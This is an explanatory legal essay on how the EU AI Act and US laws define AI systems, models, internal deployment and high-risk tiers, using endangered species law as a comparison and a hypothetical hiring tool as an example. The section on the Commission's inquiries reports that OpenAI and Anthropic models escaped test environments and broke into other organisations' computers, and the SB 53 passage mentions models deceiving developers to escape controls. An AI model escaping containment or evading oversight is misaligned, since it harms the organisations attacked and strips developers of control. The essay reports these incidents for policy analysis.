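# How Legal Definitions of AI Systems Decide What Regulation Covers, with Lessons from Endangered Species Law

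## How a legal definition decides what a rule covers

A legal definition determines what a law's words refer to, and therefore whom the law binds. A statute on "high-risk AI systems" places no duty on the maker of a system that falls outside that phrase, even if the system proves dangerous. A law's *covered category* is the set of things or parties that its definitions bring under its duties.

Uncertainty about what a rule covers costs money. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies may overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by mistake and face a penalty. The public also faces weaker compliance, more expensive enforcement and more lawsuits over what the rule means.

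### Two laws, one on software and one on wildlife

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) shows these risk levels as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top. Below them are high-risk systems, which must meet strict requirements, then systems with only transparency duties, and then all other systems, which the Act does not regulate. A system is classed as high-risk either because it has a safety role in a regulated product or because its use appears on a list. General-purpose AI models, the trained components behind products such as ChatGPT, are subject to separate rules that depend on their capabilities, with an upper tier for models with "systemic risk". Parts of the Act already apply, and the last of the high-risk rules take effect in August 2028.

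The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects animals and plants that federal officials have listed as endangered (in danger of extinction) or threatened (likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future). Once a species has this *listing*, federal agencies must ensure that the projects they run, fund or authorise do not jeopardise it or destroy its designated critical habitat. Private citizens may not "take" an endangered animal, a hunting term that the statute extends beyond killing and trapping to include harassing and harming (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Section 3. Definitions*). Permits are available for take that is incidental to another activity. Threatened species have weaker protection. In July 2026 the Trump administration removed a rule that had protected them automatically, and the Center for Biological Diversity went to court the same day (*Legal Action Seeks to Reverse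 Trump’s Gutting of Threatened Wildlife Protections*, 2026).

Species law is a useful comparison for AI law because officials have spent half a century applying it to a category whose science is unsettled. The Endangered Species Act counts subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates as "species". According to High Country News, about 75 percent of listings are full species, 20 percent subspecies and 5 percent populations, and scientists have no exact definitions for these terms. A great deal of money depends on these distinctions. *Testimony of Steven P. Quarles* told the US Senate that listing any such unit has adverse consequences for private parties, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Changes to What Harms Species Adds Risk in Logging Areas* reports the complaint that wildlife consultations lengthen an already slow permitting process.

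Every lesson from endangered species law is limited by one difference, which is that AI developers build the thing the law classifies and can change it to avoid the definition. They can retrain a system, split it, relabel it or rewrite its instructions. Landowners also try to escape the Endangered Species Act, but they can only change their land or their plans, not the species of an animal.

### One hiring tool, four tests

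A definition is easiest to read as a series of tests: whether the thing is of the kind the law regulates, whether it falls within the law's territory, whether it is exempt, and which tier it belongs to. For example, a hypothetical company in Denver sells a program called Shortlist, which reads job applications, predicts how well each applicant would perform, and gives them a score. A bank in Lisbon buys it and interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses nearly the same example to explain the Act's two main roles. The developer of a CV-screening tool is a *provider*, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and a bank that uses the tool is a *deployer*.

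Shortlist is the kind of system the Act regulates. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Shortlist clearly meets this definition because it learned from past hires how to score new applicants. It can be harder to tell whether simpler software meets it.

Having no office in Europe does not exempt the company either. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and any deployer located in the Union. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if someone uses the system's output in the Union, so the Act could apply to a New York bank that ran Shortlist on its own servers to staff a Lisbon branch.

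The Act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, most testing before a product reaches the market, and individuals' personal, non-professional use. None of these exemptions covers Shortlist, a commercial product that a bank uses to hire. The Act also exempts systems released under an open-source licence, but not those in the high-risk tier, so the company has to determine Shortlist's tier before it can tell whether an open-source release would be exempt.

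Shortlist falls in the high-risk tier. The EU AI Act's *Annex III*, the list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment, and in particular filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The EU AI Act's *Article 6* exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, however, and Shortlist does so when it predicts an applicant's performance at work. Promising that a human will make the final choice may not help either. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that the Commission's draft would still treat a tool as potentially high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The Denver company must therefore meet the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

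Suppose the company changes the program so that it only copies each applicant's details into a uniform layout. The company would have a good case that this is a narrow procedural task. It would still have to document that assessment before the sale and register the system, but the requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply. The customer and the applicants would be the same, and much of the code probably would be too.

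### Proxies, and the errors they add

Lawmakers want to cover the systems that may hurt people. Nobody can observe that danger in a product when it ships, so drafters choose a feature they can observe, called a *proxy*, to represent it. In Annex III of the EU AI Act, use in recruitment is a proxy for the risk that software will unfairly shut people out of work.

A definition is *over-inclusive* when it covers things that lack the risk the law targets, and *under-inclusive* when it misses things that have it. For example, a law that covered only software that ranks job applicants by machine learning would make both errors. It would cover a program that sets the order of interviews at a firm that interviews every applicant, but it would miss a fixed rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, which could exclude many parents. When the proxy for risk is a number, changing the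 threshold only trades one error for the other. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous systems but covers more harmless ones, so reducing both errors requires a better proxy.

The EU AI Act's high-risk tier includes AI that serves as a "safety component" of certain products. EU legislators narrowed the definition of that term in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. They wrote in the recitals that the old wording risked extending the tier beyond what the Act's risk-based approach could justify. The new definition excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

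Errors grow when one proxy rests on another. Laws on the most advanced models often use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability, because models tend to become more capable as developers spend more computation on them. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk. Suppose that 90 out of 100 dangerous models are highly capable in general, and the other 10 are small, specialised models that are dangerous in one field. A perfect test of general capability would miss the 10 small models. A compute threshold that catches nine in ten of the highly capable models would miss 9 of those and probably all 10 small ones, for a total of 19. In practice the two sets of errors can also offset each other, but drafters can't count on that. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, addressed the problem of small, specialised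 models in biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Drafters accept training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, because compute is easier to measure than either. A developer can estimate it before training begins. Capabilities generally show only in the finished model, and the tests for them are rough. Risk is the hardest to measure because it depends on who uses the model and for what.

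*Legal Considerations* describes how California's legislators tried to guard against under-inclusion and then over-inclusion in successive drafts of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained above a compute threshold, *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained above it. The second condition guarded against under-inclusion as training methods improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that condition, and the final version covered models that exceeded the threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. These changes guarded against over-inclusion, because more models would cost less than $100 million as prices fell, but they made under-inclusion the more likely error.

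### Precise rules and open standards

A precise rule sets a condition that people can check with little judgement, while an open standard names the quality that matters and leaves someone to judge whether it is present. The Biden order used both for the term "dual-use foundation model". Its standard covered models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its rule, which applied until the Department of Commerce wrote its own conditions, covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

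Any developer can apply the rule with a calculator before spending the money. But a developer who wants to stay outside the rule can also see exactly where to stop. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Precise rules also become outdated quickly. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

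Standards last longer than numerical thresholds. The Endangered Species Act calls a species endangered if it is "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its ...". The definition contains no head count, rate of decline or number of years, so officials can apply it to both whales and snails, and new methods of population biology do not make it obsolete. But standards also create uncertainty. A landowner, an official and a judge may each read "significant" differently, and the landowner may not learn whose reading counts until after a lawsuit. Shortlist's maker would face the same difficulty with the AI Act's phrase "significant risk of harm" if the bar on profiling did not settle its case.

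Many laws mix the two. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the number. The supercomputer controls show why the metric may need to change. Their unit no longer tracked what computers could do, and no new number could have fixed that.

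### Who writes the definition

A *statutory definition* appears in a law passed by a legislature, while a *regulatory definition* appears in a rule issued by an agency, usually under powers the legislature gave it. Agencies tend to have more technical expertise and can amend their rules more easily, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. Often the statute contains a broad phrase and the agency's rule fills in the details. In the EU, the Commission can similarly amend some parts of the AI Act by delegated act.

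An agency's definition can be challenged in court. US energy law covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase included motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower is not small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule under *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, although Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term. If a federal law used "frontier model" without such an instruction, any agency definition of the term would be much easier to challenge.

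An agency can also reverse its own definition, as happened with "harm" in the Endangered Species Act. The statute forbids harming an endangered animal but does not define "harm." In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined it to include significant environmental modification that injures wildlife, and in 1981 it made explicit that an animal must actually die or be injured. The definition concerned conduct, but it changed who had to worry about the law. A timber company could break the law without touching an owl, by felling the trees the owl needed. The Supreme Court upheld the definition as reasonable in 1995. In July 2026 the government withdrew it, saying it did not match the best reading of the statute. The Federal Register notice, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), adopts the reasoning of Justice Antonin Scalia's 1995 dissent, which read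 "take" to mean acts aimed at particular animals. The notice records about 358,000 public comments and does not replace the definition.

Congress had not changed the wording of the Endangered Species Act's prohibition on "take". Three lawsuits were under way within days (National Law Review, *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited “Take” Under the Endangered Species Act*, 2026). The rule rescinding the definition of "harm" was due to take effect on 14 September, and the Justice Department was still defending it in mid-October (Fortozo, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, 2026).

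## What counts as an AI system or model, and when it is on the market

Shortlist, the hypothetical hiring program, fairly clearly meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system. A simple sales forecast is a harder case, and whether the Act covers it depends mostly on the verb "infers" in Article 3(1). Another hard case is a powerful model that its developer has never sold, because coverage depends on what it means to place a model on the market. The European Commission has faced that question since the summer of 2026 in its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers.

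### The elements of Article 3(1)

Besides autonomy and inference, Article 3(1) mentions explicit or implicit objectives, possible adaptation after deployment, and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very few systems.

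"Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and biological systems that provide computing capacity. The Commission requires little autonomy. A person may supply every input by hand, as long as the system then produces an output that nobody has exactly specified. Only fully manual tools fail this test. Adaptiveness means that a system continues to learn while people use it, but the word "may" makes this optional, so a program whose developer froze it before release can still qualify.

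A system's objectives can be implicit, so the developer need not have written them down. They are also separate from the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider specifies for it. The intended purpose largely decides whether the system is high-risk. In the Commission's example, an office assistant system's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks.

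The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Commission's example of a recommendation is a candidate to hire. The recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. Recommendations and decisions both count, so a human reviewer at the Lisbon bank would not take Shortlist outside the definition. The last element, influence on an environment, is also easy to meet, because the environment can be virtual and includes data flows.

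### What "infers" leaves out

The definition excludes systems mainly through its inference requirement. According to Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The fixed rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment is therefore outside the Act.

The European Commission recognises two kinds of technique as inference. One is machine learning, such as a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled as spam or not. The other uses encoded expert knowledge. Early medical expert systems, for example, drew conclusions about a patient's symptoms from what doctors had told the programmers. A system can therefore legally count as AI even if it is decades old and has learned nothing from data.

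Under the guidelines, a sales dashboard that displays totals and trends without recommending anything is not an AI system. Neither is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a formula its programmers wrote, or a tool that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

These examples are not very consistent. The Commission excludes the chess program even though it works from rules that people encoded, much as the medical system does, and even though the Commission lists search methods among the techniques that count as inference. It accepts that the temperature forecasting program may technically use machine learning, but excludes it because a basic statistical rule can match its performance. It also excludes some more advanced machine learning, such as a model that speeds up an established weather simulation by approximating how clouds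 behave, because the model only makes an existing calculation faster.

The passage most likely to cause trouble excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted set of factors, and lenders have used it for decades to score borrowers. Suppose Shortlist's maker replaced its neural network with a logistic regression fitted to the same past hires. Applicants would notice no difference, but the company could point out that the technique has been in use for many years, which the Commission treats as a sign of "basic data processing". A regulator could answer that the program still learns from labelled examples, as the spam filter does. The regulator has the better argument, since the exclusion seems aimed at tools that make calculations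 more efficient and Shortlist is used to judge people, but the wording still gives the company an arguable case.

The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such a case. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to give a complete list of what the definition covers or excludes. The uncertainty matters little to most developers, because the Act would leave their software unregulated either way. It matters for software with a high-risk use, because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to software that falls outside Article 3(1), whatever its use.

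### Where the model ends and the system begins

The AI Act places some duties on providers of AI systems and others on providers of general-purpose AI models. It defines both terms. A general-purpose AI model is an AI model that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act does not define "AI model" itself.

This imbalance is common. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records, kept 37 studies, and searched government, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double-counting in both figures. Many of the model definitions either describe a model only as part of a system or, like the AI Act's, cover a subtype without defining "AI model" itself. Most of the definitions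 in regulations and standards go back to the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which gave governments a similar vocabulary but also spread the same ambiguities.

The missing boundary between models and systems matters in practice when someone changes part of a product and has to know whose duties the change affects. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under this proposal, a filter that blocks dangerous answers belongs to the system, so removing it would leave the model legally unchanged even though the product could become much more dangerous.

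Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It did not blame the underlying model, because components the developers had added around it drew out the content. Italy's data protection authority had the opposite difficulty when it banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after changing the system to add disclosures for users, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

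The boundary of a model is also hard to draw because developers keep working on it after its first training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model broadly, starting with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities and including whatever the provider does to it afterwards. A provider therefore can't have its model legally treated as new by fine-tuning it. Other companies that modify the model come under separate rules.

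Outside the EU, lawmakers often regulate general-purpose AI without defining it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries where nobody develops the most advanced models, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. Five researchers searched laws, guidance and national strategies in June and July 2026 and accepted only primary texts. They counted a passage as a definition only if it identified general-purpose AI, or a recognised subtype such as generative AI, as the thing it governed. They excluded passages that only used the term or defined AI in general.

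Three-quarters of the binding instruments in the survey contained no definition of general-purpose AI. Definitions appeared mainly in guidance and strategy documents, where Schwab and colleagues note that precision matters least. The figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the survey also included technology-neutral laws that target a harm typical of these models, such as voice cloning, and extend to AI-generated material. A ban on cloned voices can work without a definition of general-purpose AI, but a duty on developers to test their models needs one, because a company has to know whether the duty applies to it. The survey found no binding duty of that kind outside the EU.

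### Placing on the market and putting into service

The AI Act applies to a product only if it meets a definition and somebody has released it or started using it. A company *places* a system or a general-purpose model *on the market* when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. It *puts* a system *into service* when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or begins to use it itself in the Union for its intended purpose. If the Lisbon bank wrote and used its own version of Shortlist but never sold it, the bank would still be putting a system into service and would have a provider's duties. The definition of putting into service covers only systems, so there is no equivalent rule for a company that uses its own model.

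It is usually clear when a model is on the market. The European Commission lists the common ways of releasing one, such as offering it for download, building it into a chatbot or app, or letting other companies' software send it requests over the internet. A foreign developer can also reach the EU market through a customer. If the customer builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the developer becomes the model's provider there, unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. In that case, the customer becomes the provider.

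Three provisions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts work done solely for scientific research and development, on models as well as systems. A commercial laboratory preparing its next product would have trouble showing that its work is "solely" for that purpose. Article 2(8) is more useful to such a laboratory because it exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

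### Models that stay inside the company

AI developers often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Apollo Research, which studies AI risk, calls this *internal deployment* in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), meaning that a model or system is available only within the company that developed it. Apollo considers the use of such models to do AI research autonomously one of the most consequential cases. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read Article 2 as covering it, and objections based on the market test and on both research exemptions.

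The case against coverage starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. A developer that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone, and the rule on putting a product into service for one's own use does not mention models. Recital 97 supports this reading, stating that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

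The same proviso also supports the argument that the Act covers some models used only internally. The European Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A company whose engineers depended on an unreleased model to write the code of its public chatbot would struggle to argue that this use was inessential. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act presumes that this tier starts at 10^25 operations of training compute.

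The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model could extend coverage further. An internal model that came from the same pre-training run as a released one would count as the same model, which is already on the market. Some duties also begin early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. A defender of the narrower reading could answer that this deadline applies only to models intended for release.

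Neither side has a decisive text. Recitals help judges interpret a law but create no duties on their own, and the guidelines bind no court. The binding definition still refers to "supply" on the Union market, and a judge would have to stretch that word to cover a model running on its developer's own servers in California. The stretch is smallest when a product that Europeans use depends on the unreleased model, and largest when researchers have only tested the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) takes the cautious view that companies should not assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it out of scope.

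### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. Andrš reports that, according to OpenAI, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident. The Commission therefore has to decide whether a test is still exempt once it affects the outside world.

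The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not obviously answer this. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That describes a planned experiment, whereas these developers had planned to keep their models contained. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as arguing that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good argument about the Act's aim, but it doesn't settle which provision applies. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

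The exemption in Article 2(8) may not apply to every model involved, because it protects only what happens before release. A company that tests a model already on sale can't rely on it in the same way. Investigators could also focus on a failure before the break-in. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exemption could still block that theory if the model had never reached the market, and legal experts doubted in October that the Act went that far.

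The Commission has left open whether internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September the Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing like that of OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess incidents case by case. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

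*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control.

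As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc reports that it was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. If it fines either company and that company appeals, EU judges may have to rule on whether a model can be on the market before anyone outside its developer has used it.

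### California names internal use directly

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, largely avoids that question. The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, even if the developer hasn't released anything. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A covered developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, such as a model getting around its developer's oversight. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those internal risks.

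Wider coverage does not always bring stricter duties. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though the term also includes harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. So if a model broke into another company's computers during a test but injured nobody, its developer might not have to report it, even though SB 53 clearly covers that developer.

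## High-risk systems: categories drawn by intended use

Once software counts as an AI system and is on the EU market, the legal duties attached to it depend mainly on whether it is a *high-risk system*. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. A small model that sorts job applications is high-risk, while a far more capable one that suggests recipes is not. The provider chooses the intended use and describes it in its own documents, so it writes much of the evidence used to decide whether the high-risk duties apply to it.

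The most detailed interpretation of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Act's deadline for the guidelines was 2 February, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December. Even the final text will not bind a court, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to use it as a starting point, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

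### Products and listed uses

Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk tier. The product route, in Article 6(1), relies on Annex I, a list of EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is either a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of one, and if the law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Simple, low-risk products that manufacturers may certify themselves therefore fall outside this route.

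Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows official technical standards. The European Commission considers that using this option does not change the product's tier, so a toy with an AI safety component stays high-risk whichever procedure its maker picks. Otherwise a manufacturer could leave the tier by choosing a different procedure.

The other route, in Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. To be high-risk under this route, a system must have one of the listed uses, and operating in one of these areas is not enough. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

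Small differences in use can put nearly identical software in different tiers. In one of the European Commission's examples, a border gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip. This only verifies identity, so the gate is outside the biometric category. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system and is high-risk. Similarly, credit-scoring software is high-risk if it scores people, but not if it scores only companies.

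The employment examples are harder to defend. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs it herself is outside Annex III, because she controls it and no employer is involved. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to the same jobseeker is high-risk, even if it produces the same ranking. Control is a reasonable proxy for risk here, since an agency can keep a vacancy from someone who has nowhere else to look. But a popular job-search app could steer far more people away from good jobs than any single agency, and it would probably still be outside Annex III if only the jobseekers saw its recommendations.

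### Reading the purpose from the provider's own words

Both routes depend largely on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines by reference to the provider's instructions, sales and promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider has to determine whether the system is high-risk before putting it on the market, so a recruitment tool can be high-risk before it has processed any applications.

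Suppose the maker of Shortlist, the hypothetical hiring program, adds a line to its terms of service excluding any use in recruitment, but its website still shows a recruiter studying a list of the top twenty applicants. The European Commission would not accept the disclaimer, because a bare statement excluding high-risk uses is insufficient if the provider's presentation, examples or product positioning promotes them. This follows from the definition, which includes the sales brochure as well as the terms of service. It is also hard to see how the category could work otherwise, since a company could escape all its high-risk duties by adding one sentence to its terms.

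A product with no particular purpose is harder to classify. An office assistant, for example, may be advertised for any task involving documents and be able to rank CVs. Under the draft, if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. The European Commission applies this rule in particular to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Read literally, the rule would make many general assistants high-risk.

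A provider could object that a use it can foresee is not necessarily one it intends, since the Act treats foreseeable misuse as a separate concept and the draft places such misuse outside the intended purpose. The Commission would presumably answer that ranking CVs is not misuse of a tool sold for any document task. That answer works well against a company that advertises its product for everything. It is weaker against one whose materials never mention hiring, because a court might not infer intent from that omission.

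A provider that clearly and consistently rules out the use of its system in hiring shifts responsibility for that use to its customers. If the bank in Lisbon sets the office assistant to rank applicants anyway, it has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original provider must normally help such a successor with documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank could therefore have all of a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

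### Four exemptions and the bar on profiling

A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions. This exemption, which the European Commission calls the filter, is not available on the product route. For each condition, the table gives a tool that would meet it and a change that would make the tool lose the exemption, mostly drawn from the Commission's examples and explanations.

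| Condition | A tool that qualifies | A change that would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Labels applications as more or less useful |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in an assessment that a recruiter has finished | Replaces the assessment with a substantially different one |
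| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Audits anonymised hiring records for bias | Proposes a new assessment based on the patterns it finds |
| Preparatory task | Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Recommends a particular candidate |

The conditions are also proxies for low risk. Article 6(3) is meant for systems that pose no significant risk because they do not materially influence a decision. Under the draft, however, a system that meets a condition qualifies even if some risk remains, and the provider does not have to prove low risk separately. The European Commission compensates by reading each condition in light of the article's general aim, and narrowly, because the conditions are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Which condition a system meets matters less. The draft puts the CV database under the preparatory condition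 but describes its work as a narrow procedural task, and the result is the same under either condition.

The draft gives human review little weight in deciding whether a system is high-risk, whereas human involvement can affect coverage under some US laws on automated decisions. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what the system is for, and that high-risk systems are already required to have human oversight. The reviewer's role can only serve as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

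The bar on profiling, which keeps Shortlist in the tier, applies whichever condition a system meets. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them. The bar also protects people other than applicants. In one example, a tool that looks for departures from past hiring patterns would normally qualify for the filter, but it remains high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

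The provider applies the filter itself, and no authority has to approve the result before sale. The provider's written assessment must explain what the system is for, why its use is on the list, why a particular condition applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can request the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

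These checks depend on somebody noticing a doubtful case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the duty to register such systems in an EU database but deleted two of the required entries, including a short summary of the provider's reasons for treating the system as not high-risk. The legislators called the shorter form more proportionate. A journalist or a rejected applicant can still look up which condition a company relied on, but can no longer expect to find the company's explanation in the database.

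### One product in three parts

A company might try to qualify by splitting its software. Suppose Shortlist's maker rebuilds it as three modules. Reader extracts each applicant's education and work history and puts them into standard categories. Matcher compares the result with the job description and marks each applicant as a high or low fit. Scheduler finds interview times that suit both sides.

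We assume that all three learned from data and are AI systems. The product route does not apply, because none of them is a regulated product or a safety component of one. But the company's brochure offers them for screening job applications, a use listed in Annex III. The remaining step is to apply the filter.

Taken alone, Reader could well qualify for the exemption. The European Commission accepts that converting files and sorting degrees into standard categories can be preparatory, as long as the software does not evaluate them. Scheduler closely resembles another of the Commission's examples, a purely logistical tool that plays no part in choosing anyone. Matcher does not qualify, because it evaluates applicants, which is the substance of selection, and profiles them in doing so.

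But the draft does not allow the company to assess each module separately. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about a person. This is expressly meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules through system design. Matcher evaluates the facts that Reader supplies, so Reader loses its exemption and the two are high-risk together. Scheduler can remain outside the high-risk category if it is genuinely separable and only books interviews for people a recruiter has already chosen. If it offered the best slots to applicants whom Matcher had marked as a high fit, it would be helping to carry out the selection, and the company would struggle to argue that it was separate.

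The draft applies the same rule to agentic systems, in which AI programs carry out a series of linked actions with little supervision, but not quite consistently. One passage keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are separable and do not feed into the decision. Another denies it to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning influence. On a literal reading of that passage, Scheduler would become high-risk if an AI agent used it to book an interview. A narrower reading, which denies the exemption only to systems that influence the decision, fits Article 6(3) better because the filter exists for systems that do not. The final guidelines could easily make this clear.

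Judging the parts together also leaves open who is responsible for the whole. If three companies each sold one module and the bank connected them, the combination would be high-risk, and the bank would most likely be its provider because it gave the combination its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility along the supply chain.

### How legislators narrowed "safety component"

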